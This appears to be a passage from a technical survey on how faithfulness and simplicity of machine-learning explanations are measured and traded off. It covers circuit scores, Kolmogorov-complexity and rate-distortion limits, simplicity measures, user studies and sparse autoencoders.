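By January 2026, shared scores allowed new methods to be compared with published results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a new attribution method on Llama 3.1 with CMD and takes the older methods' results from the MIB paper. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* departs from the shared conventions by measuring a difference in probabilities instead of logits. It also raises a problem that a fixed ablation cannot solve. When GPT-2 small was given the same grammatical task in different sentence templates, the circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap. A circuit's score on one template may therefore be weak evidence about its score on another.

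The same paper argues that extremely bad scores on single inputs often come from how the score is defined, not from the circuit. When the full model's preference hardly changes from one input to the other, the score's denominator is close to zero, so a small difference between circuit and model produces a huge ratio. Miller and colleagues had found single sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

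### How wrong, and how often

The circuit score measures how much of the model's preference a circuit recovers, while IIA measures how often the answer is exactly right. In the carry-the-one example, IIA counts an answer of 33 instead of 32 as just as wrong as an answer of 900.

The two kinds of degree can rank explanations differently. Attributions P and Q each make seven predictions when the evaluator removes every combination of features from the earlier example:

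| | P = (0, 0, 0.4) | Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Mean squared error | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Largest error | 0.6 | 0.3 |

P is right more often, but each of its two errors is twice as large as any of Q's four. P has the higher rate, the two tie on mean absolute error, and Q has the lower squared error because squaring gives large errors more weight. Someone who needs exact predictions would choose P, and someone who can tolerate small errors but not large ones would choose Q. Reporting only that P is "71% faithful" and Q is "43% faithful" would hide the reason to prefer Q.

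Tests of whether reasoning models acknowledge a hint also produce rates, but each verdict is yes or no, so the rates don't reflect two differences of degree. A passing mention of the hint can count the same as a full account of its role. And where researchers detect the hint's influence by a change of answer, a hint that tips an almost even choice counts the same as one that reverses a confident answer, although failing to mention the hint misrepresents the model's reasoning far more in the second case.

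## Why must a simpler explanation differ from the model somewhere?

Explanations of large models rarely get a perfect score on any of these measures, and several researchers have argued that they cannot. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that "Explanations must be wrong." If an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, she reasons, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the model. She concludes that lenders and courts should instead use models simple enough to read.

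Jacovi and Goldberg use the pigeonhole principle to argue that lost information must lead to deviations. Under this principle, if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons. They don't work out the count, but it is easy for a small case. Three yes/no inputs can take eight combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models with a yes/no output. If every explanation must be exactly six bits long, there are only 64 explanations. Each explanation that predicts an output for every input exactly matches one model, so at least 192 of the 256 models have no exact explanation.

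The count doesn't show which models those are, though, and the model being explained may be one of the 64 exceptions. Rao has a theorem about individual models, and it requires a measure of how simple a function is.

### The complexity gap theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on a fixed general-purpose computer. Switching to a different computer changes K(f) by at most a constant, because a translator between the two machines has a fixed length. A table of a function's yes/no outputs for every combination of 20 yes/no inputs takes 2²⁰ bits, about a million. But if the function returns yes exactly when most of its inputs are yes, a one-line program can replace the table, so K(f) is small.

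Rao's complexity gap theorem concerns a model f and an explanation g:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

Here c is a constant that depends only on the computer. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose f and g agree on every input. Then they are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f. This means that K(f) is at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler. (The proof never uses c, so any g with K(g) < K(f) will do.)

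The theorem is hard to apply to a particular network. Vereshchagin and Vitányi note in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that a computation can approximate Kolmogorov complexity from above but not from below. The length of any program for f is an upper bound on K(f), but no general method can show that a shorter program doesn't exist. In practice, people test inputs to find differences between an explanation and a network.

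### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation differs from the model on at least one input. Suppose a model takes 100 yes/no values as input and returns their parity (yes when an odd number of them are yes), except on one arbitrary input, where it returns the opposite. An exact program has to identify that exception, which usually takes about 100 bits. The explanation "parity" is simpler, and it is wrong on only one input in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The error matters a great deal if that input is a password that opens a back door, and hardly matters otherwise.

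Rao also gives a lower bound on the size of the largest error, which depends on how close two different outputs can be. The largest error must be 1 for yes/no outputs, but the bound is zero for a model that can return any number. For example, an explanation that rounds a model's probabilities to three decimal places may differ from the model on nearly every input, but never by more than 0.0005.

The theorem measures the complexity of the function, not of the network that computes it. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, calculate that the weights of a billion-parameter model take up 16 billion bits in a standard format, while a person reading English nonstop takes in about 4 billion bits a year. The list of weights is a complete explanation, but it is too long for anyone to read. But its length is only an upper limit on the function's complexity. If the weights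 compute parity, for example, the function has an exact explanation one line long.

This case also qualifies Rudin's remark. She allows that an explanation can be completely faithful when the original model is itself interpretable. The parity network has a completely faithful explanation even though nobody could read parity off its weights, so the explanation is still useful. Real networks may only approximate such a formula, as GPT-2 small did when Li and colleagues trained it on "(A and B) or C".

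K(f) depends on the model's behaviour on all possible inputs, including ones that nobody will ever send. Suppose a model has 100 yes/no inputs. When the first is no, it returns the parity of the others, and when the first is yes, it looks up the answer in a random table with 2⁹⁹ entries. The table makes K(f) enormous, but if the first input is always no in practice, the explanation "parity of the others" matches the model exactly on every input that occurs.

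Rao's lemma states that every explanation simpler than the model has an error above zero, whether we measure the worst-case or the expected error. This is true of the worst-case error, but the expected error can be zero when the input distribution gives some inputs a probability of zero, as it is for the parity explanation in the table example.

In the proof, Rao replaces f with a function f′ that matches it on the inputs that occur and does something simple elsewhere. He argues that f′ cannot be much simpler than f, because f′ plus a list of corrections would then be too short a description of f. This step fails because the corrections can take as many bits as the replacement saved, in this case about 2⁹⁹. Rao's further result that a perfect explanation needs exactly K(f) bits relies on the lemma, so for expected error it also requires a distribution that reaches every input.

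The theorem also assumes that an explanation predicts an output for every input. The rule "if C is yes, the output is yes" is simpler than the model "(A and B) or C" and never wrong about the model's output, because it makes no prediction when C is no. Jacovi and Goldberg need the same assumption to infer that an explanation deviates from the model because it loses information, since an explanation can also lose information by leaving cases out.

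Rao's theorem concerns a model's outputs, not the reasoning that Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about. "(A and B) or C" and "(A or C) and (B or C)" are the same function, with the same Kolmogorov complexity, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish an explanation that describes the right steps from one that describes the wrong ones. Rudin thinks describing the wrong steps is the more important error. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race could imitate one that doesn't.

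Suzuki and Wang suggest including the steps by treating the network's internal values as part of its output. Rao's theorem then implies that an explanation simpler than this enlarged function must get some output or internal value wrong. But this only covers explanations that predict all the internal values. A program with three named steps describes three places in the network, and the theorem gives no reason to think those descriptions are false.

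### A limit for models that generate text

Suzuki and Wang prove a related result that links the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the model's task. For them, an explanation of the model's behaviour on input x is completely faithful if a fixed program can compute from it the probability of every possible output, to any precision. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to the correct output y, and C(y|x) the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Leaving out smaller terms, they show that

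length of the explanation in bits − log₂ Q(y|x) ≥ C(y|x)

We can see why by treating the explanation as part of a code for y. Someone who has x and the explanation can calculate the probability of each possible output, and then needs only about −log₂ Q(y|x) more bits to identify y. For example, an output with probability 1/8 needs three more bits. The explanation and these extra bits describe y, so together they cannot be shorter than its shortest description.

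Suppose the correct answer to a prompt takes at least 10,000 bits to describe, and the model produces it half the time. Given a completely faithful explanation of the model, specifying that answer takes about one more bit, so the explanation itself needs at least about 9,999. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a short explanation cannot be completely faithful to a model that performs well in a complex environment. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

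The inequality places no limit on explaining a model that answers yes or no, such as a loan model. The correct answer never takes more than a few bits to describe, so even a very short explanation satisfies the inequality. For language models, how much it limits explanations depends on the complexity of the correct outputs, which Suzuki and Wang admit nobody can compute in practice. Because text generation worked poorly until models became large, they think this complexity is high, which is a reasonable guess but not part of the proof.

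Suzuki and Wang leave explanations that are only partly faithful to future work. For yes/no functions, information theory already has an answer.

### How much must an explanation lose?

Rate–distortion theory studies how many bits it takes to store data when some errors are acceptable. Here the data are the model's table of outputs. With n yes/no inputs the table has N = 2ⁿ entries, and for a random function each entry is the result of a coin toss. Let e be the share of entries that the explanation gets wrong. The calculation uses the binary entropy function:

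H(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

For an error rate e of at most one half, the argument is a more careful version of the pigeonhole count:

1. A single explanation is within error rate e of at most 2^(N·H(e)) functions, a standard bound that Vereshchagin and Vitányi use.
2. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of k bits or less.
3. Together, these explanations come within error rate e of fewer than 2^(k+1+N·H(e)) functions.
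4. There are 2^N functions in total, so the share that has a good enough explanation is below 2^(k+1−N·(1−H(e))).

This share is tiny unless k is close to N·(1 − H(e)). A random function therefore needs about 1 − H(e) bits for each possible input. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's results imply that this many bits, up to a comparatively small term, are also enough to approximate any table.

The table compares this minimum with a crude method, which copies part of the model's table and gives every remaining entry whichever answer is more common among them. That answer is right for at least half of the remaining entries, so copying a share 1 − 2e of all entries keeps the error rate at or below e.

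| Error rate | Minimum bits per input | Bits per input by copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.50 |

Rao claims a much stronger limit, but the copying method disproves it. His Theorem 2.21 states that for nearly every random function, any explanation of up to 2ⁿ − n bits (less a constant), or almost one bit per input, has an error rate of at least 25%. Copying 60% of the table uses about 0.6 bits per input and gives wrong answers for at most half of the remaining 40%, which is 20% of all inputs.

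The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao correctly shows that a fixed explanation matches a random function on at least three quarters of the inputs with probability at most exp(−N/8), which is about 2^(−0.18N). He then multiplies by the number of explanations, roughly 2^k. The product is small only if k is below about 0.18N. When k is close to N, the product is about 2^(0.82N), which is greater than 1 and therefore useless as an upper bound on a probability.

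Setting e = 1/4 in the four steps gives a corrected theorem:

For a random yes/no function of n inputs, any explanation with an error rate of 1/4 or less has a complexity of more than (1 − H(1/4))·2ⁿ − n − 1 bits, which is about 0.19·2ⁿ bits. This holds with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

Rao's broader point, that random functions have no good short explanations, still holds after the correction. For a random function of 30 yes/no inputs, an explanation that is wrong a quarter of the time still needs about 200 million bits. A 10,000-bit explanation, roughly a page of text, would be wrong at least 49.8% of the time for almost every such function, which is at best slightly better than tossing a coin.

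### Why trained models may compress better

A large network with many inputs cannot compute a typical random function, because it doesn't have enough weights. With 34 yes/no inputs, a table listing a function's output for every combination of inputs has about 17 billion entries, more than the 16 billion bits in Suzuki and Wang's billion-parameter model. With 100 inputs, the table has about 10³⁰ entries, and the network's weights determine all of them.

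This also weakens the lower limit on what an explanation must lose. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that, up to small terms, an approximation with error rate e needs at least K(f) − N·H(e) bits, because the approximation and a list of its errors together describe f exactly. For a network of 16 billion bits with 100 yes/no inputs, this bound falls to zero once the explanation may be wrong on a little over 200 million of the 10³⁰ input combinations. Beyond that point, the bound doesn't rule out a short explanation, and whether one exists is an empirical question.

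Theory also does not determine how quickly the error falls as an explanation gets longer. Vereshchagin and Vitányi construct a table for which a very small addition to the explanation, at around 0.08 bits per input, halves the best possible error rate from 1/3 to 1/6. Rao's theorem of diminishing returns applies only beyond some unspecified level of complexity. Every model satisfies it trivially once the explanation is as long as K(f), because the error is then zero and cannot fall further.

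There is some evidence that neural networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports an experiment with ten-layer networks that have seven yes/no inputs, for which there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Almost all of these functions are close to incompressible, but when the researchers drew the networks' parameters at random 100 million times, simple functions came up far more often than they would have if functions had been picked uniformly. The bias was weaker in what the paper calls the chaotic regime, where most draws still gave complex functions. The networks were untrained and had only seven inputs, so the experiment is only weak evidence about large trained models.

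Rudin reports that when data come as a table of meaningful features, simple and complex models usually differ little in accuracy. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This is good evidence that the prediction task has a simple solution, but weaker evidence that COMPAS itself has a simple explanation, because two equally accurate models can still disagree about many defendants.

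Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explaining Any ML Model?* that a surrogate that explains an image classifier in terms of pixels will either match it poorly or be almost as complex as the classifier, because any accurate function from pixels to objects is complicated. They propose describing the classifier in terms of shapes and objects instead. An explanation that mentions ears and whiskers can be short because it leaves out how to find an ear among the pixels. A complete program would have to include that part, but a human reader already knows what an ear looks like.

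## How is the simplicity of an explanation measured?

Subhash and colleagues define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort a user needs to understand it, but they observe that the published formulas all measure some kind of size. Each form of explanation has its own measure of size.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, these sizes are easy to calculate, because most of them describe the explanation as written, not the shortest program that would do the same job. However, rewriting an explanation can change its size without changing any of its predictions.

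### Attributions and rationales

The simplest measure is the number of features in the explanation. For a rationale, this is the number of features it names. For an attribution, *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) counts the features with nonzero scores.

Counting treats a score of 0.001 like a score of 0.9. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, instead measure how evenly an attribution spreads importance over the features. They ignore the signs of the scores and divide each score by the total, which gives every feature a share pᵢ. The complexity is the entropy of the shares:

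complexity = −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ

It is 0 when one feature has all the importance, and log₂ n when n features have equal shares. (Bhatt and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make every value about 31% smaller but never change a ranking.) Entropy and the feature count can disagree:

| Attribution | Features used | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | 4 | 0.42 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |

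The first attribution is simpler by entropy and the second by number of features. A reader who only wants the main reason can stop after the first number in the first attribution, but a reader who has to check every feature mentioned has twice as many to check there as in the second.

The first attribution has an entropy of 0.42 bits, but this is not its length, since writing down four scores takes far more bits. Subhash and colleagues also doubt that entropy always matches what people find complex. Entropy is still used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which compares attributions to single words with attributions to interactions between phrases. A longer list can reach a higher entropy, and the paper compares the methods on lists of the same length.

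Averaging simple explanations can produce a more complex one, as measured by entropy. If one method gives two features the scores (−1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), each explanation has an entropy of 0. Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest entropy possible for two features. Bhatt and colleagues wanted to reduce errors by averaging methods, so they designed procedures that move towards the average only while the entropy falls.

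A third measure, the effective complexity of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, is the smallest number of top-ranked features that must be fixed to keep the model's expected error below a chosen tolerance when the other features vary. One attribution for the earlier model, 0.6·max(A, B) + 0.4·C, with all inputs at 1 is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If we fix only C and let A and B each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output falls by 0.6 a quarter of the time, so the mean squared error is 0.09. If we also fix A, the error is 0. The effective complexity is therefore 1 at a tolerance of 0.1 and 2 at a tolerance of 0.05, although the attribution uses three features.

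### Trees, rules and curves

People usually measure a decision tree's simplicity by its number of leaves (the end points, each with a prediction) or its depth, the largest number of tests on any path from the top to a leaf. A tree for "(A and B) or C" that tests C first, then A, then B has four leaves, while one that tests A first needs five. Both have a depth of three and give identical predictions. Renftle and colleagues mention another measure, the number of steps needed to compute an output. If all eight combinations of A, B and C are equally likely, the first tree takes 1.75 tests on average and the second takes 2.25.

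Subhash and colleagues collect several simplicity measures for a set of if-then rules, including the number of rules, the length of the longest rule, the total number of conditions and the number of features that recur in nested conditions. For example, "If C, yes; if A and B, yes; otherwise no" has two rules besides the default and three conditions in all, and its longest rule has two conditions.

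*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposed three measures that apply to any model or surrogate: the number of features used, interaction strength and the complexity of the main effects. A main effect is the curve that shows how the output changes with one feature on average. According to *Feature Interactions*, a page of scikit-explain's software documentation, a main effect complexity of 1 means a straight line, and higher values mean more complicated shapes.

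*Interaction function*, documentation for an R package, describes the usual way to measure interaction strength, which is to add up the features' separate effects and find how much of the variation in the output their sum leaves unexplained. For "(A and B) or C" with equally likely inputs, the best sum of three separate effects explains 11/15 of the variance, so the interaction strength is 4/15, or about 27%. This figure is the same for both trees because it depends only on the function they compute. For the rule "y = C", the interaction strength is 0.

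Molnar and colleagues wanted to measure interaction strength because plots of one feature at a time can mislead when interactions are strong. Interaction strength is less suitable as a general measure of simplicity. Parity has an interaction strength of 100%, the maximum, because no single input helps predict the output, yet a reader can learn the rule from one sentence.

### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

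Researchers measure a circuit by its nodes (the components in it) or its edges (the connections between them). The two counts can disagree, as the counts for trees and rules can:

| Form | First explanation | Second explanation | First is simpler by | Second is simpler by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 6 leaves, depth 5 | 8 leaves, depth 3 | leaves | depth |
| Rules | 1 rule with 6 conditions | 3 rules with 2 conditions each | number of rules | longest rule |
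| Circuit | 10 nodes, 25 edges | 15 nodes, 14 edges | nodes | edges |

Many researchers also want a circuit to be minimal, which *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes as having no unnecessary components. A minimal explanation needn't be the smallest one. When A, B and C are all yes, the rationale {A, B} is enough to determine the output and neither feature can be removed, but {C} is also enough and is half the size.

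A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's internal values as a weighted sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The standard measure of simplicity is the number of features that are active (have a non-zero weight) for each input.

### Small explanations with large parts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that counting entities treats an intricate object and a simple one as equal. In GPT-2 small, an attention head (one of the model's 144 attention mechanisms) has nearly 200,000 weights, while a neuron in the layers between the attention layers has about 1,500. Each counts as one entity if the researcher draws it as one node.

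*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) compares two descriptions of a classifier. The first has three elements: an input wire, an output wire and a single box containing a 4-by-64 grid of weights. The second separates the part that deals with colour from the part that deals with animals. It has nine elements, one of which needs only a 2-by-32 grid. The paper's measure counts what is inside the boxes as well as the elements themselves, and it gives the nine-element description a lower complexity (1,744) than the three-element one (2,096).

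A short explanation can also hide complexity in its vocabulary. Renftle and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that relies on one number, the first principal component of an email's numerical representation. The formula is as short as possible, but it would not satisfy a user who doesn't know what the number means. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compare the features to an alphabet and the explanation method to a grammar, and propose measuring each separately. They measure the features by mutual information, which is how much the features reveal about the original input. On data about the handwriting of twelve medieval copyists, replacing exact measurements with ranges lowered the mutual information from 8.80 to 0.92, although the explanation still listed ten features.

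Description length is an attempt to measure all of this in one unit. It is the number of bits needed to write the explanation in a fixed code, including definitions of any terms the reader doesn't already know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore define it relative to a background theory, the knowledge that the explanation doesn't need to include.

A calculation with sparse autoencoders shows the effect. Suppose a layer has 768 internal values, every number takes 8 bits, and we want to describe the layer on 2²⁰ inputs, about a million. A dictionary entry is a list of 768 numbers, so it takes 6,144 bits. Listing an active feature takes 8 bits for its weight, plus the bits for its position in the dictionary (12 for 4,096 entries, 20 for 2²⁰). We also assume that all the options below reproduce the layer equally well.

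| Dictionary | Active features per input | Bits to list them | Dictionary bits per input | Total bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 entries | 16 | 320 | 24 | 344 |
| 2²⁰ entries | 12 | 336 | 6,144 | 6,480 |
| One entry for each input | 1 | 20 | 6,144 | 6,164 |
| None (list the values) | – | – | – | 6,144 |

Memorising every input as its own dictionary entry is the simplest option when measured by active features, but worse than having no explanation when measured by description length. This option needs no weight, because the weight is always 1. The result for the 2²⁰-entry dictionary depends on how many inputs share the bits needed to describe it. With a thousand times more inputs, its total falls to about 342 bits, compared with 320 for the small dictionary.

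Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that in earlier work by Ayonrinde and others, judging sparse autoencoders by description length instead of the number of active features gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size and avoided unwanted feature splitting, in which one feature breaks up into several narrower ones. They still call the right measure of simplicity for interpretability an open question. Description length depends on the code and on what the reader already knows, and bits of different kinds may not take equal effort to understand.

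### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kinds of complexity matter to people. They wrote sets of rules by hand about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed responses from the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check whether a given one was right, or to judge whether that would change if one fact about the alien were different.

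Each additional defined concept, such as a name for a combination of conditions, added about 6 seconds to the time readers took to answer correctly. Each additional line added about 1 second, and each additional term in a rule's output about 2, though these two effects were statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same conditions in more rules had no significant effect. Readers also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was defined on a separate line than when it was left inside the rules that used it. This surprised Lage and colleagues, who suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

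None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first, and they think people simply took more time over harder explanations. The task mattered more, as participants made more mistakes and took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer when they had to judge the effect of a change than when they had to predict a recommendation.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) did find effects on errors. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. In the first three, the model used two or eight features, and only some participants saw its formula. On ordinary apartments the two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions after rounding, and the formula shown was the model itself, so differences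 in faithfulness cannot explain the results.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, and people who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than those who saw no formula. But the short formula did not help people notice the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The exception was the experiment where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the last experiment, which used only the two-feature model, a warning that the apartment was unusual removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment.

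Both studies tested laypeople on short rules or simple formulas, so they are weak evidence about how an engineer copes with a circuit of several hundred edges.

### Which comparisons are legitimate?

Comparing the simplicity of two explanations is safest when they share the same form and vocabulary, and one is smaller on at least one measure and no larger on any other. The result then doesn't depend on how the measures are weighted. For example, a rule set and the same set with a redundant rule deleted meet these conditions.

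When the measures disagree, the choice between them should depend on how the reader will use the explanation. The depth of a decision tree matters to a clerk who works through it by hand for one applicant, because depth limits how many questions the clerk has to answer. The number of leaves matters more to an auditor who has to check every prediction the tree can make.

In the reading times of Lage and colleagues, one new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. The ratio was much smaller in an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), where a concept added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds and a unit of explanation length added 3.3 to 3.8. New concepts added more time than extra length in both versions, so it is reasonable to be more wary of new concepts than of extra lines, but not to convert one into the other at a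 fixed rate.

Comparisons between different forms of explanation are harder to justify. An attribution's entropy of 1 bit can't be compared directly with a tree's four leaves. Description length can compare the two if the same code and the same assumed knowledge apply to both. An experiment can also compare them if similar readers use both explanations for the same task, but its conclusion applies only to that task. For example, people who saw the two-feature formula were good at predicting the model's outputs but poor at catching its mistakes.

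Any of these comparisons also needs to report how faithful both explanations are, because an empty explanation has size zero on every measure. Effective complexity already includes a tolerance for error, so plotting it against fidelity would partly compare fidelity with itself.

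## How much faithfulness is lost as explanations get simpler?

Replacing the model "(A and B) or C" with the rule "y = C" removes two variables and introduces one error in eight inputs. To judge whether that is a good trade, we need to know how faithful other explanations with two, one or no variables could be. One explanation dominates another if it is at least as simple and at least as faithful, and better in at least one of these respects. The explanations that no other explanation dominates form the fidelity–simplicity frontier. We can't make these explanations simpler without losing fidelity, or more faithful without adding complexity.

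The running example is small enough to check every possible rule. The table gives a best rule for each number of variables, first with all eight inputs equally likely, then with A and B each yes 90% of the time and C yes 10% of the time.

| Variables | Best rule, equal inputs | Right | Best rule, unequal inputs | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always yes | 5/8 (62.5%) | always yes | 82.9% |
| 1 | C | 7/8 (87.5%) | A | 90.9% |
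| 2 | A or C | 7/8 (87.5%) | A and B | 98.1% |
| 3 | (A and B) or C | 8/8 (100%) | (A and B) or C | 100% |

If all inputs are equally likely, the first variable adds 25 percentage points of accuracy, the second adds nothing and the third adds 12.5. Correcting the last error requires both A and B, so adding only one of them doesn't improve accuracy. "A or C" is off the frontier because "y = C" is simpler and just as accurate.

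With unequal inputs, the gains shrink from 8.0 points to 7.2 to 1.9. "y = C" is no longer on the frontier, since it would be right only 27% of the time. The shape of a frontier therefore depends on the input distribution as well as the model.

### Choosing a point on the frontier

One way to choose is to set a limit on either complexity or error and then do as well as possible on the other. Rao defines a function for each version:

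- ε(k) is the lowest error that any explanation of complexity k or less can achieve.
- κ(δ) is the lowest complexity that achieves an error of δ or less.

In the running example with equal inputs, ε(2) = 1/8 and κ(1/8) = 1. Both functions describe the same curve, since an error of δ is possible within complexity k exactly when k is at least κ(δ). A limit on complexity suits a notice with room for only a few reasons, while a limit on error suits a reader for whom mistakes have serious consequences.

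The other way is to minimise a weighted sum:

error + λ × complexity

Here λ is the weight given to each unit of complexity. At λ = 0.1, an extra variable must reduce error by at least 10 percentage points to be worth including. The sums for zero to three variables are then 0.375, 0.225, 0.325 and 0.3, so "y = C" has the lowest sum, as it does for any λ between 1/16 and 1/4. The full model has the lowest sum below that range, and "always yes" does above it.

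Minimizing a weighted sum of error and number of features can miss some explanations on the frontier. Suppose the best explanations with one, two and three features have errors of 10%, 9% and 0%. The two-feature explanation is on the frontier, but no penalty per feature selects it. Any penalty low enough to justify the second feature, which reduces error by one percentage point, also justifies the third, which reduces it by nine. Someone who has room for only two features needs to set that limit directly.

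A slight cut in an explanation's complexity can make its error jump. If a model returns the parity of 100 yes/no inputs, a rule that uses all 100 is always right, but leaving out one input makes it right only half the time. Rao takes his theorem of diminishing returns as a sign that such jumps won't happen, and as support for choosing the simplest explanation with an acceptable error. But the theorem holds trivially for explanations as complex as the model, so it doesn't limit the error of simpler ones.

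### Surrogate trees and heat maps

Surrogate trees, an older tool used mostly for models of tabular data, can need far more leaves to become more faithful when there are many features. A construction of Rao's illustrates this. Suppose a model has d features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and its output changes by at most L per unit of distance. If we divide each feature's range into m equal parts and let the surrogate return a single value in each of the resulting mᵈ boxes, its error is at most L√d/(2m). To halve this limit, we have to double m, which multiplies the number of boxes, or leaves of a tree, by 2ᵈ. With two features that is four times as many leaves, and with ten it is 1,024 times as many.

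These figures are for a uniform grid, and a tree can do much better because it doesn't have to split where the model is flat. The lower limit on the error that Rao claims for every such model cannot hold, because a model with a constant output meets the condition and a tree with one leaf matches it exactly.

For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a heat map that scores each pixel. The plain gradient scores a pixel by how much a tiny change to it would alter the output. Gradient maps tend to look grainy, so many methods smooth them. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, which amounts to explaining a blurred version of the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) call the difference between the gradients of the original and blurred networks the "explanation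 gap".

Most methods never construct the stand-in explicitly, so the gap is estimated indirectly. The estimate uses a heat map's expected frequency as a measure of its complexity. This frequency is high when scores change sharply from pixel to pixel. The estimated gap is the difference in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the heat map.

They also trained a second network. The usual one relied on ReLU, a function that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, with a sharp corner in between. The other used a version with the corner rounded off. The table gives average results over 1,000 images (the scale is arbitrary, and lower is better throughout):

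| Heat map | Complexity, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Complexity, rounded | Gap, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

Within one network, the definition of the gap guarantees a trade-off, so these figures are not evidence of one. For any map smoother than the plain gradient, complexity and gap add up to the plain gradient's complexity (here, 0.286 + 0.104 = 0.390). The plain gradient also has a gap of zero by definition, whether or not it helps explain the decision. Expected frequency doesn't depend on where a pattern lies in the image, so moving all the heat from the dog to the grass would leave the estimated gap unchanged. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage.

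The comparison between the networks is more informative. The plain gradient of the rounded network is much simpler than any smoothed map of the ReLU network, even without any blurring. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Because ReLU networks usually learn faster, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a set accuracy for each dataset. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how much less accurate a rounded network would be than a ReLU network if both were trained to the end.

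### Sparse autoencoders

Frontiers for sparse autoencoders usually set fidelity against the number of active features. To measure fidelity, researchers put the autoencoder's output back into the network in place of the layer's own values and check how much worse the network predicts. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which studies a network trained on the board game Othello, uses this formula:

loss recovered = (loss with autoencoder − loss with layer zeroed) / (original loss − loss with layer zeroed)

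This score has the same form as the circuit score. If the loss is 3 originally, 8 with the layer zeroed and 3.5 with the autoencoder in place, the score is 0.9.

Two autoencoders are hard to compare unless they use about the same number of features, since one may be more faithful only because it uses more. At their default settings, the eight types in *From States to Dynamics* averaged between 32.5 and 1,808 active features, so the paper compared versions with roughly 219.

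The type of autoencoder makes a large difference to how accurately it reproduces its input, even at a matched number of features. *ClasSAE* (2026) tests five types with a target of 380 active features. The standard type, which ended up with 346, reproduces 89.9% of the variance in its input. The best type reproduces 98.6%, with hardly any loss of simplicity.

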